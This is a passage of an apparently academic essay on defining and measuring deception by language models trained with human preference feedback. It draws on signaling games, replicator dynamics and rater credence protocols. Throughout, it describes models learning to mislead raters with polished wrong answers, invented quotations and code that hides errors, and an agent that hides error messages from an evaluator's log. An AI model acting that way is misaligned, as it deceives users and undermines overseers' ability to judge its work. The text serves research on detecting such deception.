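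*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias toward 50%. Healy and Kagel found much less misreporting in a new experiment. On the question about the jar, between 92% and 97% of people working alone gave the right answer, with or without figures on the screen. Healy and Kagel also had people work in pairs and found little evidence of deliberate distortion in their chat messages. They suspect that the slider in the earlier study made answers inexact, but caution that their experiment differed in too many ways to count as an exact replication.

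Most rating now takes place online, where complicated payments may do more harm than good. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule with asking people without paying them for accuracy. The binarized rule took more time and effort and produced larger errors. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the researchers' own network, it did so even among people who were good with numbers.

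These studies disagree about how much harm the figures do, but none found that showing them made reports more honest. It therefore seems best to tell raters that honesty gives them the best chance of a prize and to supply the formula on request. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, only one of 60 students asked for it. A larger uncertainty is that the main tests of honesty used questions with known probabilities, whereas there is no way to look up a rater's real credence in a chatbot's argument.

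### How well confidence tracks accuracy

An honest credence can be a poor guide to the truth. If a rater is 85% sure of their answers and right 69% of the time, the 85% is still a good measure of what they believe, and correcting it before computing how far a signal moved them would be a mistake. Calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, is a separate property.

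People who have just interacted with an AI tend to be too confident. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with a human or AI persuader. Their average confidence was 85% and their accuracy 69% after the introductory conversations, and 78% and 61% after the final ones. In the final conversations, confidence moved toward the persuader's position by an average of 54 percentage points.

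Explanations can raise confidence without helping people judge the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had people answer a question alone, then see an AI's answer, then its explanation. Accuracy was 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but confidence rose significantly. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found something similar in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their experiments had 301 participants, according to the review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), and longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the team matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's accuracy.

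*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), gives separate figures for right and wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. They assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation.

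| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. Their figures do not support this very well. The one-sided argument raised acceptance by 13.6 points for right answers and only 3.8 points for wrong ones, so it helped people somewhat to tell them apart. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way, so the differences between those figures could be due to chance. The participants also rated their confidence, but the comparisons between explanations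 use only the yes-or-no judgments.

Two-sided arguments have a mixed record. *Confirmation bias* (2025) measured the odds people gave to a language model's guess before and after they interacted with the model. Arguments for both possible answers did not improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they did improve it on the questions the model had got wrong.

The debate experiment by Michael and colleagues comes closest to the measurement the definitions require. Nineteen people, mostly student debaters, took part in 413 sessions. In each, a judge who could not read the story stated a credence at the start and again after every round of argument. The researchers scored judges by the log of their final credence in the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Everyone received an hourly wage and the score determined only a judge's place on a leaderboard, so the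 experiment tested the log score as a motive but not as a basis for pay.

When judges heard from one human expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they picked the right answer in 74% of sessions but gained an average of only 0.01 bits per round, compared with 0.09 bits when two human experts debated. Overconfidence can produce this combination. A judge who is right 74% of the time gains 0.17 bits over a starting credence of 50% by always stating 74%, but loses 0.18 bits by always stating 95%, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In every version of the experiment, judges who stated between 90% and 100% were right less often than that.

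These averages combine sessions with an honest expert and sessions with a dishonest one. To find out whether arguments for wrong answers misled the judges, a researcher would have to compute the change for the dishonest sessions alone.

### What asking for a credence changes

Asking people what they think before they see a model's answer may make them harder to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less blindly on an AI when they have to engage with its explanation before deciding, and stating a credence first could have a similar effect. People may also defend an answer they have already given. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to it when it conflicted with their own. More confident people may have known more,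 so this does not show that asking made people resist the AI's answer. But a study that asks every participant for a prior could underestimate how often ordinary users are misled.

A researcher can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which raters see the argument and estimating their prior beliefs from the raters who don't see it. Comparing the two groups gives the argument's average effect but not the change in any one rater, so this method works best alongside before-and-after questions.

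A rater who spends three minutes with a passage learns from the passage as well as from the model's argument, so measuring the passage's contribution also requires a group that spends the same three minutes without the argument. The result depends on the time limit too, since a rater's credence after three minutes may be a poor predictor of their credence after thirty. Allowing more time is not always enough, because raters may not use it. Michael and colleagues' judges could continue a debate for as long as they liked, but in 25% of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round.

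### Differences between raters, and how to average them

The choice of raters can change the result considerably. Michael and colleagues' two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared 21 judges and found that their accuracy varied most when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, the case that matters most for deception. Wen and colleagues screened out people who agreed with whatever the model said, which excluded some of the receivers whom a persuasive wrong answer would mislead most easily.

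Averaging the raters' credences before scoring them can conceal that some were misled. Suppose two raters each start with a credence of 0.5 in the truth, and an argument moves one to 0.9 and the other to 0.1. Their average credence is still 0.5, but one rater gained 0.85 bits and the other lost 2.32, an average loss of 0.74 bits. The Brier score also worsens on average. Researchers should score each rater first and average afterward.

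Careless reporting can make a harmless argument look misleading. Suppose raters' beliefs stay at 0.5 throughout, but at the end half of them carelessly report 0.7 and the other half 0.3. Their log scores fall by an average of 0.13 bits, although the argument hasn't changed their beliefs. Raters who answer the same questions without seeing an argument make similar errors, so subtracting their average change in score removes most of this effect.

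### A protocol

The following procedure would measure both credences at a reasonable cost. It suits questions with two possible answers. For programs, the states are "correct" and "faulty", and the program replaces the argument.

1. Choose questions that both models answer wrongly in the same way, and mix in enough correctly answered ones that raters cannot assume every answer is wrong.
2. Assign raters at random to an argument from the reference policy, an argument from the trained model, or no argument. Give all three groups the same source material and the same time.
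3. Ask for a credence after the question, again after the bare answer, and again at the end. Have raters type a whole number from 1 to 99, which avoids both inexact sliders and infinite log scores.
4. In each group, ask a random half of the raters only for the final credence. If their final credences differ from those of the other half, the earlier questions have affected the result.
5. Pay a fixed fee, plus a prize that depends on one response drawn at random. If the draw picks a credence, the Brier score sets the chance of winning. If it picks the final verdict, the rater wins if the verdict is right. Paying for only one response removes the temptation to use one answer as insurance against another.
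6. Tell raters that honest answers give them the best chance of the prize, and provide the formula on request. Include a few questions with known probabilities, such as the jar of marbles, to see how accurately these raters report.
7. Compute each rater's change in log score, separately for wrong and right answers. Report the average, the share of raters who moved away from the truth, and the same results with the Brier score. A single fall from 50% to 1% costs 5.6 bits and could dominate a small sample.
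8. Recruit enough raters. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 bit, an experiment needs about 390 independent changes per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 bits. Several answers from the same rater are not independent, so the real number of answers has to be higher.

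## What the sender gains and what the receiver loses

A fall in a rater's log score shows that an answer misled the rater, but honest mistakes also lower the score. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe a capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakes something for a predator. The others learn something false, but the caller has not deceived them. Low-ranking capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. The call misleads the listeners in both cases, so the difference must lie with the sender. Most biological definitions require the sender to benefit from the misleading call, and this benefit explains why the call keeps recurring.

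### Two tests of benefit

To say that a sender benefits, we have to say compared with what. Skyrms compares its payoff with what it would have received if the receiver had known the true state. Fallis and Lewis object that a signal can pass this test while it is dying out. In their Game 2 there are two equally likely states, with these payoffs (the sender's first):

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
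| State 1 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| State 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

In state 1 the sender uses signal 1 in 3/4 of cases and signal 3 in the rest. In state 2 it uses signal 1 in 3/8 of cases, signal 2 in 3/8 and signal 3 in 1/4. After signal 1 the probability of state 1 is 2/3, so the receiver chooses act 1. Signal 2 occurs only in state 2, so the receiver chooses act 2. Signal 3 is equally common in both states and carries no information, so the receiver chooses the safe act, act 3.

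When the sender uses signal 1 in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The sender gets 4. It would have got 0 if the receiver had known the state, because the receiver would have chosen act 2, so by Skyrms's test the sender benefits. But signal 3 would have given the sender 12, and the average payoff in state 2 is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5. Skyrms usually assumes that signals evolve by the replicator dynamics, under which a signal becomes less common in a state if its payoff is below the average there. Signal 1's payoff is below average, so its use in state 2 declines. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the sender's use of it may be a mere accident.

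Skyrms's test can also miss deception. In Game 3, the sender has only two signals for three states. In one of these states, a truthful signal gives the sender a payoff of 2 and a misleading one gives 5, so the misleading signal spreads. But the sender does not benefit under Skyrms's test, because it would have received 10 if the receiver had known the state.

With preference training, the first kind of error is the bigger worry. A rater who knew an answer was wrong would reject it, so nearly every wrong answer a rater accepts gets a higher reward than it would have if the rater had known. This includes clumsy answers that training is getting rid of.

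The result of the reinforcement test also depends on what else the sender does, because that changes the average. Suppose the sender in Game 2 used signal 3 in only 1/8 of cases in each state, signal 2 in half of state-2 cases, and signal 1 in all other cases. The receiver would respond as before, but the average in state 2 would be 3, and signal 1 would now be spreading. Similarly, training could reinforce a misleading answer early and eliminate it later, once the model finds an answer that scores better.

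Fallis and Lewis also apply the test to whole strategies. The original strategy in Game 2 earns an average of 8.3, which is better than always revealing the state (6) but worse than always sending the same signal (12). So whether it benefits the sender depends on which strategy the sender used before.

### Reward as fitness

In training, the payoff is the reward and the prompt takes the place of the state, since the question settles which answer is right. The rival signals are the answers the model might give. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of answer *i*, *r*ᵢ its reward, and *r̄* the average reward for that prompt, weighted by the probabilities. The replicator dynamics are

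d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Some training algorithms compute this average explicitly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean. PPO, which Wen and colleagues used, estimates a baseline instead.

To see how close the match is, suppose that each answer has its own adjustable weight *z*ᵢ, and that its probability is e^(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms over all answers. Differentiating the average reward with respect to one weight gives

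∂*r̄*/∂*z*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

This looks like the replicator equation, but it describes the change in the weight, and converting weights into probabilities introduces the probabilities a second time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for two classes of answer, good and bad, with an extra factor of *p*(1 − *p*). This factor slows learning when one class is rare, but never changes the direction of learning.

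With three answers, the plain gradient and the replicator dynamics can move an answer's probability in opposite directions. For example, if the answers have probabilities 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 and rewards 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.65. The second answer's reward is above that average, so the replicator dynamics would make it more common. But the plain gradient makes it rarer, because the first answer's weight grows much faster.

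The match becomes exact with the natural gradient instead, which measures each step by how far the probabilities move. This update adds *ηr*ᵢ to each weight, where *η* is the step size, so it multiplies each probability by e^(*ηr*ᵢ) and then rescales them to add up to 1. As *η* approaches zero, this becomes the replicator equation. An exact match also requires a separate weight for each answer and exact average rewards, not estimates from a few samples.

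Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The most important difference is that a language model uses the same weights for every answer, so rewarding a confident argument on one prompt changes the model's answers to others. Training therefore reinforces habits as well as particular answers. Whether an answer earns above-average reward for its prompt is a good first test of whether training will reinforce it, but the result still has to be checked against what the trained model does.

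The payoff should also include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the RLHF reward as the reward model's score minus *β* times the divergence from the reference policy. For a single answer, this is *r*ᵢ − *β* log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ is the answer's probability under the reference policy. An answer's payoff therefore falls as the answer becomes more probable. The process settles when all answers have the same payoff, which happens when *p*ᵢ is proportional to *q*ᵢe^(*r*ᵢ/*β*). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes this as a compromise between the reward and the reference policy.

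Suppose a misleading answer has a probability of 0.10 under the reference policy and scores one point more than every alternative. With *β* at 0.5, training raises its probability to 0.45. By then its payoff is no higher than the average, so a test that checked only whether the answer was still becoming more common would miss it. Fallis and Lewis face the same problem in their main example of deception, where the misleading signal's payoff is exactly the average of 10. They still count the signal as deceptive because it is part of an equilibrium, which explains why it persists. For a trained model, we should likewise count a misleading answer as deceptive if training has made it more common and now keeps it common.

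Rad and colleagues also show that wrong answers as a class take over if a grader passes them more often than right answers. If it passes right answers more often, the wrong ones die out, and grading errors only slow this down. Experiments on Python programming with artificial grading errors confirmed this boundary.

However, this result assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% of the time, a plain wrong answer 40% of the time and a polished wrong answer 10% of the time, and a grader passes these at rates of 60%, 20% and 90%. The average pass rate is 47%, so the right answer and the polished wrong answer both become more common, while the plain wrong answer becomes rarer. At first the model becomes more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. If training continues under the replicator dynamics, the polished wrong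 answer eventually replaces the right answer too.

### Did the answer spread because it misled?

Misleading people could be a side effect of training, like the thumping of a heart. Artiga and Paternotte point out that hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to long answers, and people happen to find long answers convincing. Training would then produce long wrong answers that mislead people, but it would have produced them even if nobody had been convinced. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned to write longer, worse answers from a reward model fitted to upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site.

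Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how training spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an answer, and *ω* the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the average amount of the trait is then

Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

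The first term is positive if answers with more of the trait gain probability. The second term reflects changes in the trait score of the same answer, and is zero if that score is fixed. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, a trait that was not part of the reward rose when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and fell when the correlation was negative.

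A trait can spread even when it isn't correlated with reward. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* finds that when two ways of completing a task earn the same reward, training can exaggerate whichever one the model favored at the start. Researchers should repeat a training run before concluding that the reward favored a trait.

Soubki and colleagues introduce the idea with the long-tailed widowbird, whose females prefer males with long tails. The example is an odd choice because, in the experiment they cite, males with feathers glued onto their tails had more mating success, so tail length seems to have caused the success and not just correlated with it. But the experiment uses the right sort of test. Researchers can find out why an answer scored well by adding or removing one feature and leaving the rest alone.

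They also need to know whether the feature works by misleading the judge. They can check this by scoring each version again after telling the judge that the answer is wrong. The scores in this table are invented.

| Version of the same wrong answer | Judge does not know | Judge knows it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| With extra length | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| With an invented quotation | 1.2 | −1.0 |

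Extra length adds a point whether or not the judge knows the truth, so the judge rewards length for its own sake. The quotation adds a point only if the judge doesn't know the truth, so its reward depends on misleading the judge. This test uses Skyrms's comparison with a fully informed receiver, but applies it to the difference in payoff between two signals instead of to the sender's whole payoff. It therefore gives the right result in Game 3, where the misleading signal earns the sender 3 more than the other signal, but would lose that advantage if the receiver knew the state.

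Lewis signaling games do not need such a test, because their payoffs depend only on the state and the act, so a signal can affect the sender's payoff only through the receiver's response. A reward model scores the signal itself, which leaves a gap in Fallis and Lewis's approach when we apply it to training. They say that the sender must benefit from misleading the receiver, but their test of reinforcement checks only that the misleading signal raises the sender's payoff, so the long answer would pass.

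Artiga and Paternotte define something as deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and succeeds in doing so. Its function is the effect that explains why selection favored it. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends this approach to people, who can deceive without intending to if the function of their behavior is to mislead.

If rewarding length causes the misleading answers, developers can penalize length and expect fewer of them. But if the cause is rewarding the model for convincing the judge, a model that can no longer use length may find another way to convince it.

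In Wen and colleagues' study, training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which also got wrong programs past the raters. Training did not reward the tangled code that hid errors, which may have been a side effect of something else, such as the limit on program length.

### Who benefits, and for how long?

A policy gets nothing comparable to the meal an animal gets by deceiving its prey, since reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights. The nearest biological parallel is a benefit to genes. Fallis and Lewis, following Skyrms, count a benefit to the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender, which lets them include animals that mislead others in ways that harm themselves but help their relatives. In a language model, the counterpart of the gene is a disposition, such as a habit of supporting answers with invented quotations. The disposition benefits if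 training makes it more common.

Researchers can measure reward separately from the change in probability, so "benefit" is not just another word for spreading. The claim that a habit spread because it earned more reward can therefore be false, as it is for the rare answer under the plain gradient.

Treating the training process or the developer as the one who benefits explains less. The training process reaches a higher score but has no interests that the score could serve. The developer may sell more of a product that people approve of, but sales reinforce the model's habit only if they affect what the developer trains or releases next. A developer who wanted correct answers may also be harmed. Wen and colleagues warn that approval from misled evaluators can make a model seem to be improving when it isn't.

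A language model might also come to pursue reward as a goal, and reward would then benefit it in a more ordinary sense. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favors reasoning about reward over behavior that earns reward without such reasoning, and suggests that more varied training makes the reasoning more likely. The signaling definitions do not require the language model to have this goal, because a rewarded habit becomes more common either way.

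Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so nothing can reinforce the habit further. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the habit keeps its function because function depends on history. They also accept Godfrey-Smith's version of this view, in which a trait's function comes from whatever has recently maintained it. That version fits language models less well, because a developer may leave a model unchanged for a long time. Selection can still continue among whole models, however, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

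If deception depends on a model's history, then RLHF can make a model deceptive but a random fault in the weights cannot, even if both produce exactly the same answers and mislead users equally. Artiga and Paternotte accept the parallel result in biology, where they say a sudden mutation that makes many animals misuse a signal is like a collective error. This distinction seems right for explaining why a model misleads people, since the two causes need different remedies, but to protect users it is enough to know that the answers mislead.

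### When the person misled never gave the reward

In Wen and colleagues' study, the rewards that trained the models came from two reward models and a pair of program tests, not from the raters. The team designed the test reward to imitate how the raters checked programs, but the raters gave their verdicts after training, so those verdicts had no effect on it. If deception requires the sender to gain from misleading that particular receiver, the models did not deceive these raters, however many wrong answers the raters accepted.

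Requiring the sender's benefit to come from the person it misleads is too strict. A hog-nosed snake plays dead to deter predators. Fooling hikers has never helped a snake survive, but a hiker who takes the snake for dead isn't mistaken by accident, because hikers and predators read the same signs of death. Similarly, training reward can count as the benefit even when the person misled never supplied it, provided that whatever earned the reward exploited a weakness that the judge and the person share.

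The proviso needs evidence. Wen and colleagues note that a model can learn directly from the training reward but not from the raters' approval, so it can mislead the raters only if the tricks it learned from the reward also work on them. This is more plausible if the reward came from judgments similar to the raters'. It is therefore more plausible for the task-specific reward model than for the general one, although the people whose judgments the task-specific model learned from, unlike the raters, had no time limit.

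Researchers could test for a shared weakness by checking whether the wrong answers that score highest in training also mislead raters most. The overall correlation between program rewards and human verdicts is not enough to test this, because it includes correct programs, which both the tests and the raters tend to approve.

The Price equation can measure how training changes the rater's average loss. Let *s* be the number of bits of accuracy that a rater loses from reading a wrong answer. Suppose 80% of wrong answers are plain and cause no loss, while 20% are polished and cause a loss of 1.3 bits. If a training step raises the polished share to 24%, the average loss rises from 0.26 to about 0.31 bits, and the covariance term equals the difference. If the raters meanwhile learn to distrust polish, *s* itself changes, and the equation's second term measures that change. The equation would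 give the same figures for a hitchhiking trait, which spreads only because it occurs alongside a trait under selection, so it cannot replace the test with an informed judge.

### Must the receiver lose?

Skyrms's definition requires the sender to benefit "at the expense of the receiver", and he measures the receiver's loss against what it would get if it knew the true state. In Game 2, a receiver that responds to signal 1 in state 2 gets 0 instead of 10.

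A paid rater in the reading task who accepted a wrong answer earned $1.50 less than for a correct verdict, whatever the question was about. That difference gave raters a reason to be careful, but it does not measure how much a wrong answer would harm someone who relied on it. An undetected fault in a program, for example, could ruin a company's accounts or spoil a hobby project. The customers in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment come closer to real users, because the study scored what they bought.

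The case for requiring harm to the receiver is that many biologists do so and that it directs attention to the misleading answers that matter. Artiga and Paternotte report McWhirter's argument that a sensible definition must consider the interests of both sender and receiver, or it will count errors as deception. But his example is an error that also hurts the sender, so requiring that the sender benefit would exclude it without a condition on the receiver.

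Fallis and Lewis reject the requirement that the receiver be harmed, because such harm does nothing to explain why the sender keeps misleading. Skyrms was ambivalent about the requirement, and they quote him as saying he does "not think that much hangs on the choice". Harm can also be hard to establish. Artiga and Paternotte describe Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a male named Nikkie and afterward limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, but nobody knows whether he lost anything by leaving Yeroen alone.

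Requiring harm would also exclude small shifts in credence. In the earlier example of polished arguments, the receiver accepts an answer only if its credence that the answer is right exceeds two-thirds. If an argument for a wrong answer raises this credence from 0.5 to 0.6, it misleads the receiver but does not harm it, because the receiver still rejects the answer.

Some deception helps its target. Suppose a tutoring model falsely tells a struggling student that they are close to passing an exam. The student, who would otherwise have given up, keeps practicing, passes, and gives the model a high rating. If the model learned to say such things because students believed them and therefore rated them highly, the message meets every condition for deception except harm. Under Skyrms's definition, it would not be deceptive, since the student did better than they would have by knowing the truth.

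Birch (2019), in *Altruistic deception*, wants a definition that includes such cases but excludes information that is useful but ambiguous. He requires the sender to exploit the receiver strategically, which means getting the receiver to act in a way that suits a different situation by making that situation seem more likely. The tutor's message meets this requirement because it gets the student to practice a little more, which is the right response for a student who is nearly there, by making them think they are nearly there.

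Artiga and Paternotte go further and also drop the requirement that the sender benefit. They cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which some people told lies that cost them a little and helped somebody else a lot. They found no real examples of animal deception that helps its target or harms the deceiver, so they invented some. In one, a monkey that can spot a new predator warns its group with the alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that is not ideal but is better than staying put, while the caller draws attention to itself. Such a call could still evolve by saving the caller's relatives, so Fallis and Lewis can count that as a benefit to the caller's genes.

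Dropping the benefit condition would make little difference to answers shaped by reward, because training would tend to remove a habit that consistently lowered the reward. Dropping the harm condition matters more because it adds cases of flattery and false reassurance that leave people no worse off. Researchers can include these cases and still report harm by recording what each receiver did after reading the answer and what they lost as a result.

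## Choosing the baseline: the model before preference training and its rivals

Even if a trained model's answer misled a rater, preference training may not be the cause. Suppose raters start with a credence of 0.5 in the truth, and wrong answers leave them at 0.3 when they come from the model before training and at 0.4 when they come from the trained model. Both models mislead raters, but training has reduced the harm. If the figures are 0.7 and 0.6 instead, perhaps because clumsy arguments reveal the errors, neither model misleads raters, but training has still lowered the credence they end up with.

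Researchers decide whether a signal misleads by comparing the rater's credence before and after it. They must also compare the trained model with another policy to decide whether training made the sender more misleading, and the result depends on which policy they choose.

### Misuse of a signal

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, builds a comparison between senders into the definition of deception. The receiver knows how senders use a signal on average, but not how any particular sender uses it. As Fallis and Lewis set out the definition, a sender *G* misuses signal *M* in state *S* if

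P(*S* | *M* from *G*) > P(*S* | *M* from the population)

and, for at least one false state *S*′,

P(*S*′ | *M* from the population) > P(*S*′ | *M* from *G*)

A receiver who relies on the average will then give the truth too little probability and a falsehood too much. With only two states, the first error implies the second. Misuse counts as deception if the sender also benefits, which McWhirter judges by Skyrms's test.

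In the earlier example of polished arguments, suppose the population polishes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and one sender polishes 60% of its wrong answers. A polished answer is wrong with probability 0.20 if it comes from the population and 0.43 if it comes from this sender. The sender therefore misuses polish whenever it polishes a wrong answer.

Fallis and Lewis argue that misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. If all senders follow the same strategy, none departs from the average, so none can misuse a signal, however misleading it is. The population's polished wrong answers lower the rater's credence in the truth from 0.5 to 0.2, but they do not count as misuse.

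A sender can also misuse a signal while informing the receiver. Suppose the population's signal moves the probabilities of three states from 1/3 each to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A rogue sender uses the signal only in the first two states, so the correct probabilities given the rogue's signal are (1/2, 1/2, 0). When the rogue sends it in the first state, both conditions hold, because the receiver assigns 2/5 instead of 1/2 to the true state and 1/5 instead of 0 to the third. The receiver is still closer to the truth than before the signal, when it assigned 1/3 to the true state.

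McWhirter's dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, says the definition allows universal deception in equilibrium. That is consistent with Fallis and Lewis's point as long as the population is mixed. If half the senders use a signal only in state 1 and the other half use it only in state 2, the average sender's signal carries no information about the state, and every sender departs from that average.

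A model that becomes more honest can meet the conditions too. If training cuts the share of wrong answers that are polished from 20% to 5%, a polished answer is right with probability 0.94, but raters who learned the model's old habits still estimate 0.8. The model now misuses polish on its right answers. Only the benefit condition prevents this from counting as deception, because a rater who knew the truth would have accepted those answers anyway.

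### Did raters ever learn the old model's habits?

The model before RLHF can stand in for McWhirter's population only if raters have learned how it uses its signals. Wen and colleagues' raters had little chance to learn this, because they practiced on only ten outputs and then judged unlabeled outputs from the models before and after RLHF. If each program received one verdict, each of the ten programming raters judged about 50 programs, half from each model. Anything they learned from these programs would have reflected the average of the two models' habits.

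Raters probably learned what to expect from confident arguments mostly from textbooks, journalism, colleagues and other chatbots. Compared with those sources, the model before RLHF may also be a rogue sender, because it invented evidence in the reading task, and most writers the raters had learned to trust do not invent evidence.

McWhirter's account fits a chatbot product better. Users may spend months with one version before its developer replaces it, and they then read the new version's answers with expectations formed on the old one. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* asks whether a signal is still deceptive once receivers have "priced in" the sender's habits. Under McWhirter's definition, the new version cannot misuse a signal once it is the only sender and users know its habits.

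Developers also train in many rounds, so several earlier models may be available as baselines. If each of five rounds raised the false-acceptance rate by 4 points, researchers running a study the size of Wen and colleagues' could dismiss each increase as noise. Comparing the final model with the one before the first round would show a rise of 20 points.

### Looking better than the reference

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares whole policies instead of single signals. The policy sees everything that happens, while the human evaluator sees only part of it. In one example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the evaluator reads. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks the agent either hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the agent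 to hide its errors.

Let *G* be the true return (the total reward) from what the policy did, and *G*ₒ the return the evaluator expects from what they saw. The errors are

overestimation: *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)

underestimation: *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ)

Let *J* be a policy's average true return and *J*ₒ its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues then define two faults relative to a reference policy:

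- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation and its apparent return are both higher than the reference's.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation and its true return are both lower than the reference's.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work. The advisor learns more about the work, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

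A policy with lower true return but higher apparent return than the reference must show at least one of these faults. This follows because *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ always equals *G*ₒ − *G*, so the averages of the two errors differ by *J*ₒ − *J*. That difference is larger for such a policy than for the reference, so its average overestimation must be higher or its average underestimation lower. The changes in return already meet the other condition in each definition, so higher overestimation makes this deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation makes it overjustification.

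For a model that answers questions, the return can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The apparent return is then the probability the rater assigns to the answer being right. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right (*J*) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average credence in right answers | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average credence in wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.60 |
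| Apparent return (*J*ₒ) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Average overestimation | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Average underestimation | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The trained policy shows both faults. It counts as overjustifying because its accuracy fell while its defenses of right answers improved, and the definition requires only that these two changes occur together. The label seems unfair, though, because nothing suggests that the policy gave up accuracy to improve those defenses.

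Lang and colleagues' main theorem uses the truly optimal policy as the reference for judging the policy that RLHF would produce with unlimited comparisons. This isolates the harm done by the evaluator's limited view, but nobody has a truly optimal language model. The proof works for any two policies, so the model before RLHF can also be the reference, though the result then applies only if training lowered true performance. If accuracy rose, a researcher has to check directly whether the definitions are met.

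Direct checks can give odd results. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly, and an evaluator who knows this but cannot tell which answers are right assigns each a credence of 0.1. Average overestimation is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Training then raises accuracy to 50%, and the evaluator, who knows this too, raises the credence to 0.5. Overestimation rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and apparent return rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The policy therefore meets the definition of deceptive inflation, even though it is five times as accurate as before and the evaluator's estimate of its accuracy is exactly right.

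The gap between apparent and true return is zero for both policies in this example. Lang and colleagues prove that it is always zero for an ideal Bayesian evaluator who knows the policy, though they call that assumption unrealistic. The evaluator still overrates some answers and underrates others, but the errors cancel. Researchers who report deceptive inflation should therefore also report this gap.

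An evaluator can also overestimate an optimal policy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the action intended to produce the best result often produces the worst one, so a safer action is the right choice. The evaluator cannot distinguish the safer action's result from the best one and overrates it.

### What the drift penalty does to signals

The model before RLHF, or reference policy, is also part of the training objective, because the usual penalty keeps the trained model close to it. Training with this penalty converges to the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(*r*/*β*) and then rescaled, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

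Now suppose the policy can see the state but the reward cannot. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, for example, the reward model never saw the story. The reward for a signal *M* is then the same in every state, and

*p*(*M* | *S*) = *q*(*M* | *S*) e^(*r*(*M*)/*β*) / *Z*(*S*)

where *q* and *p* are the signal's probabilities under the reference and trained policies, and *Z*(*S*) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Dividing the expression for one state by the expression for another removes the reward:

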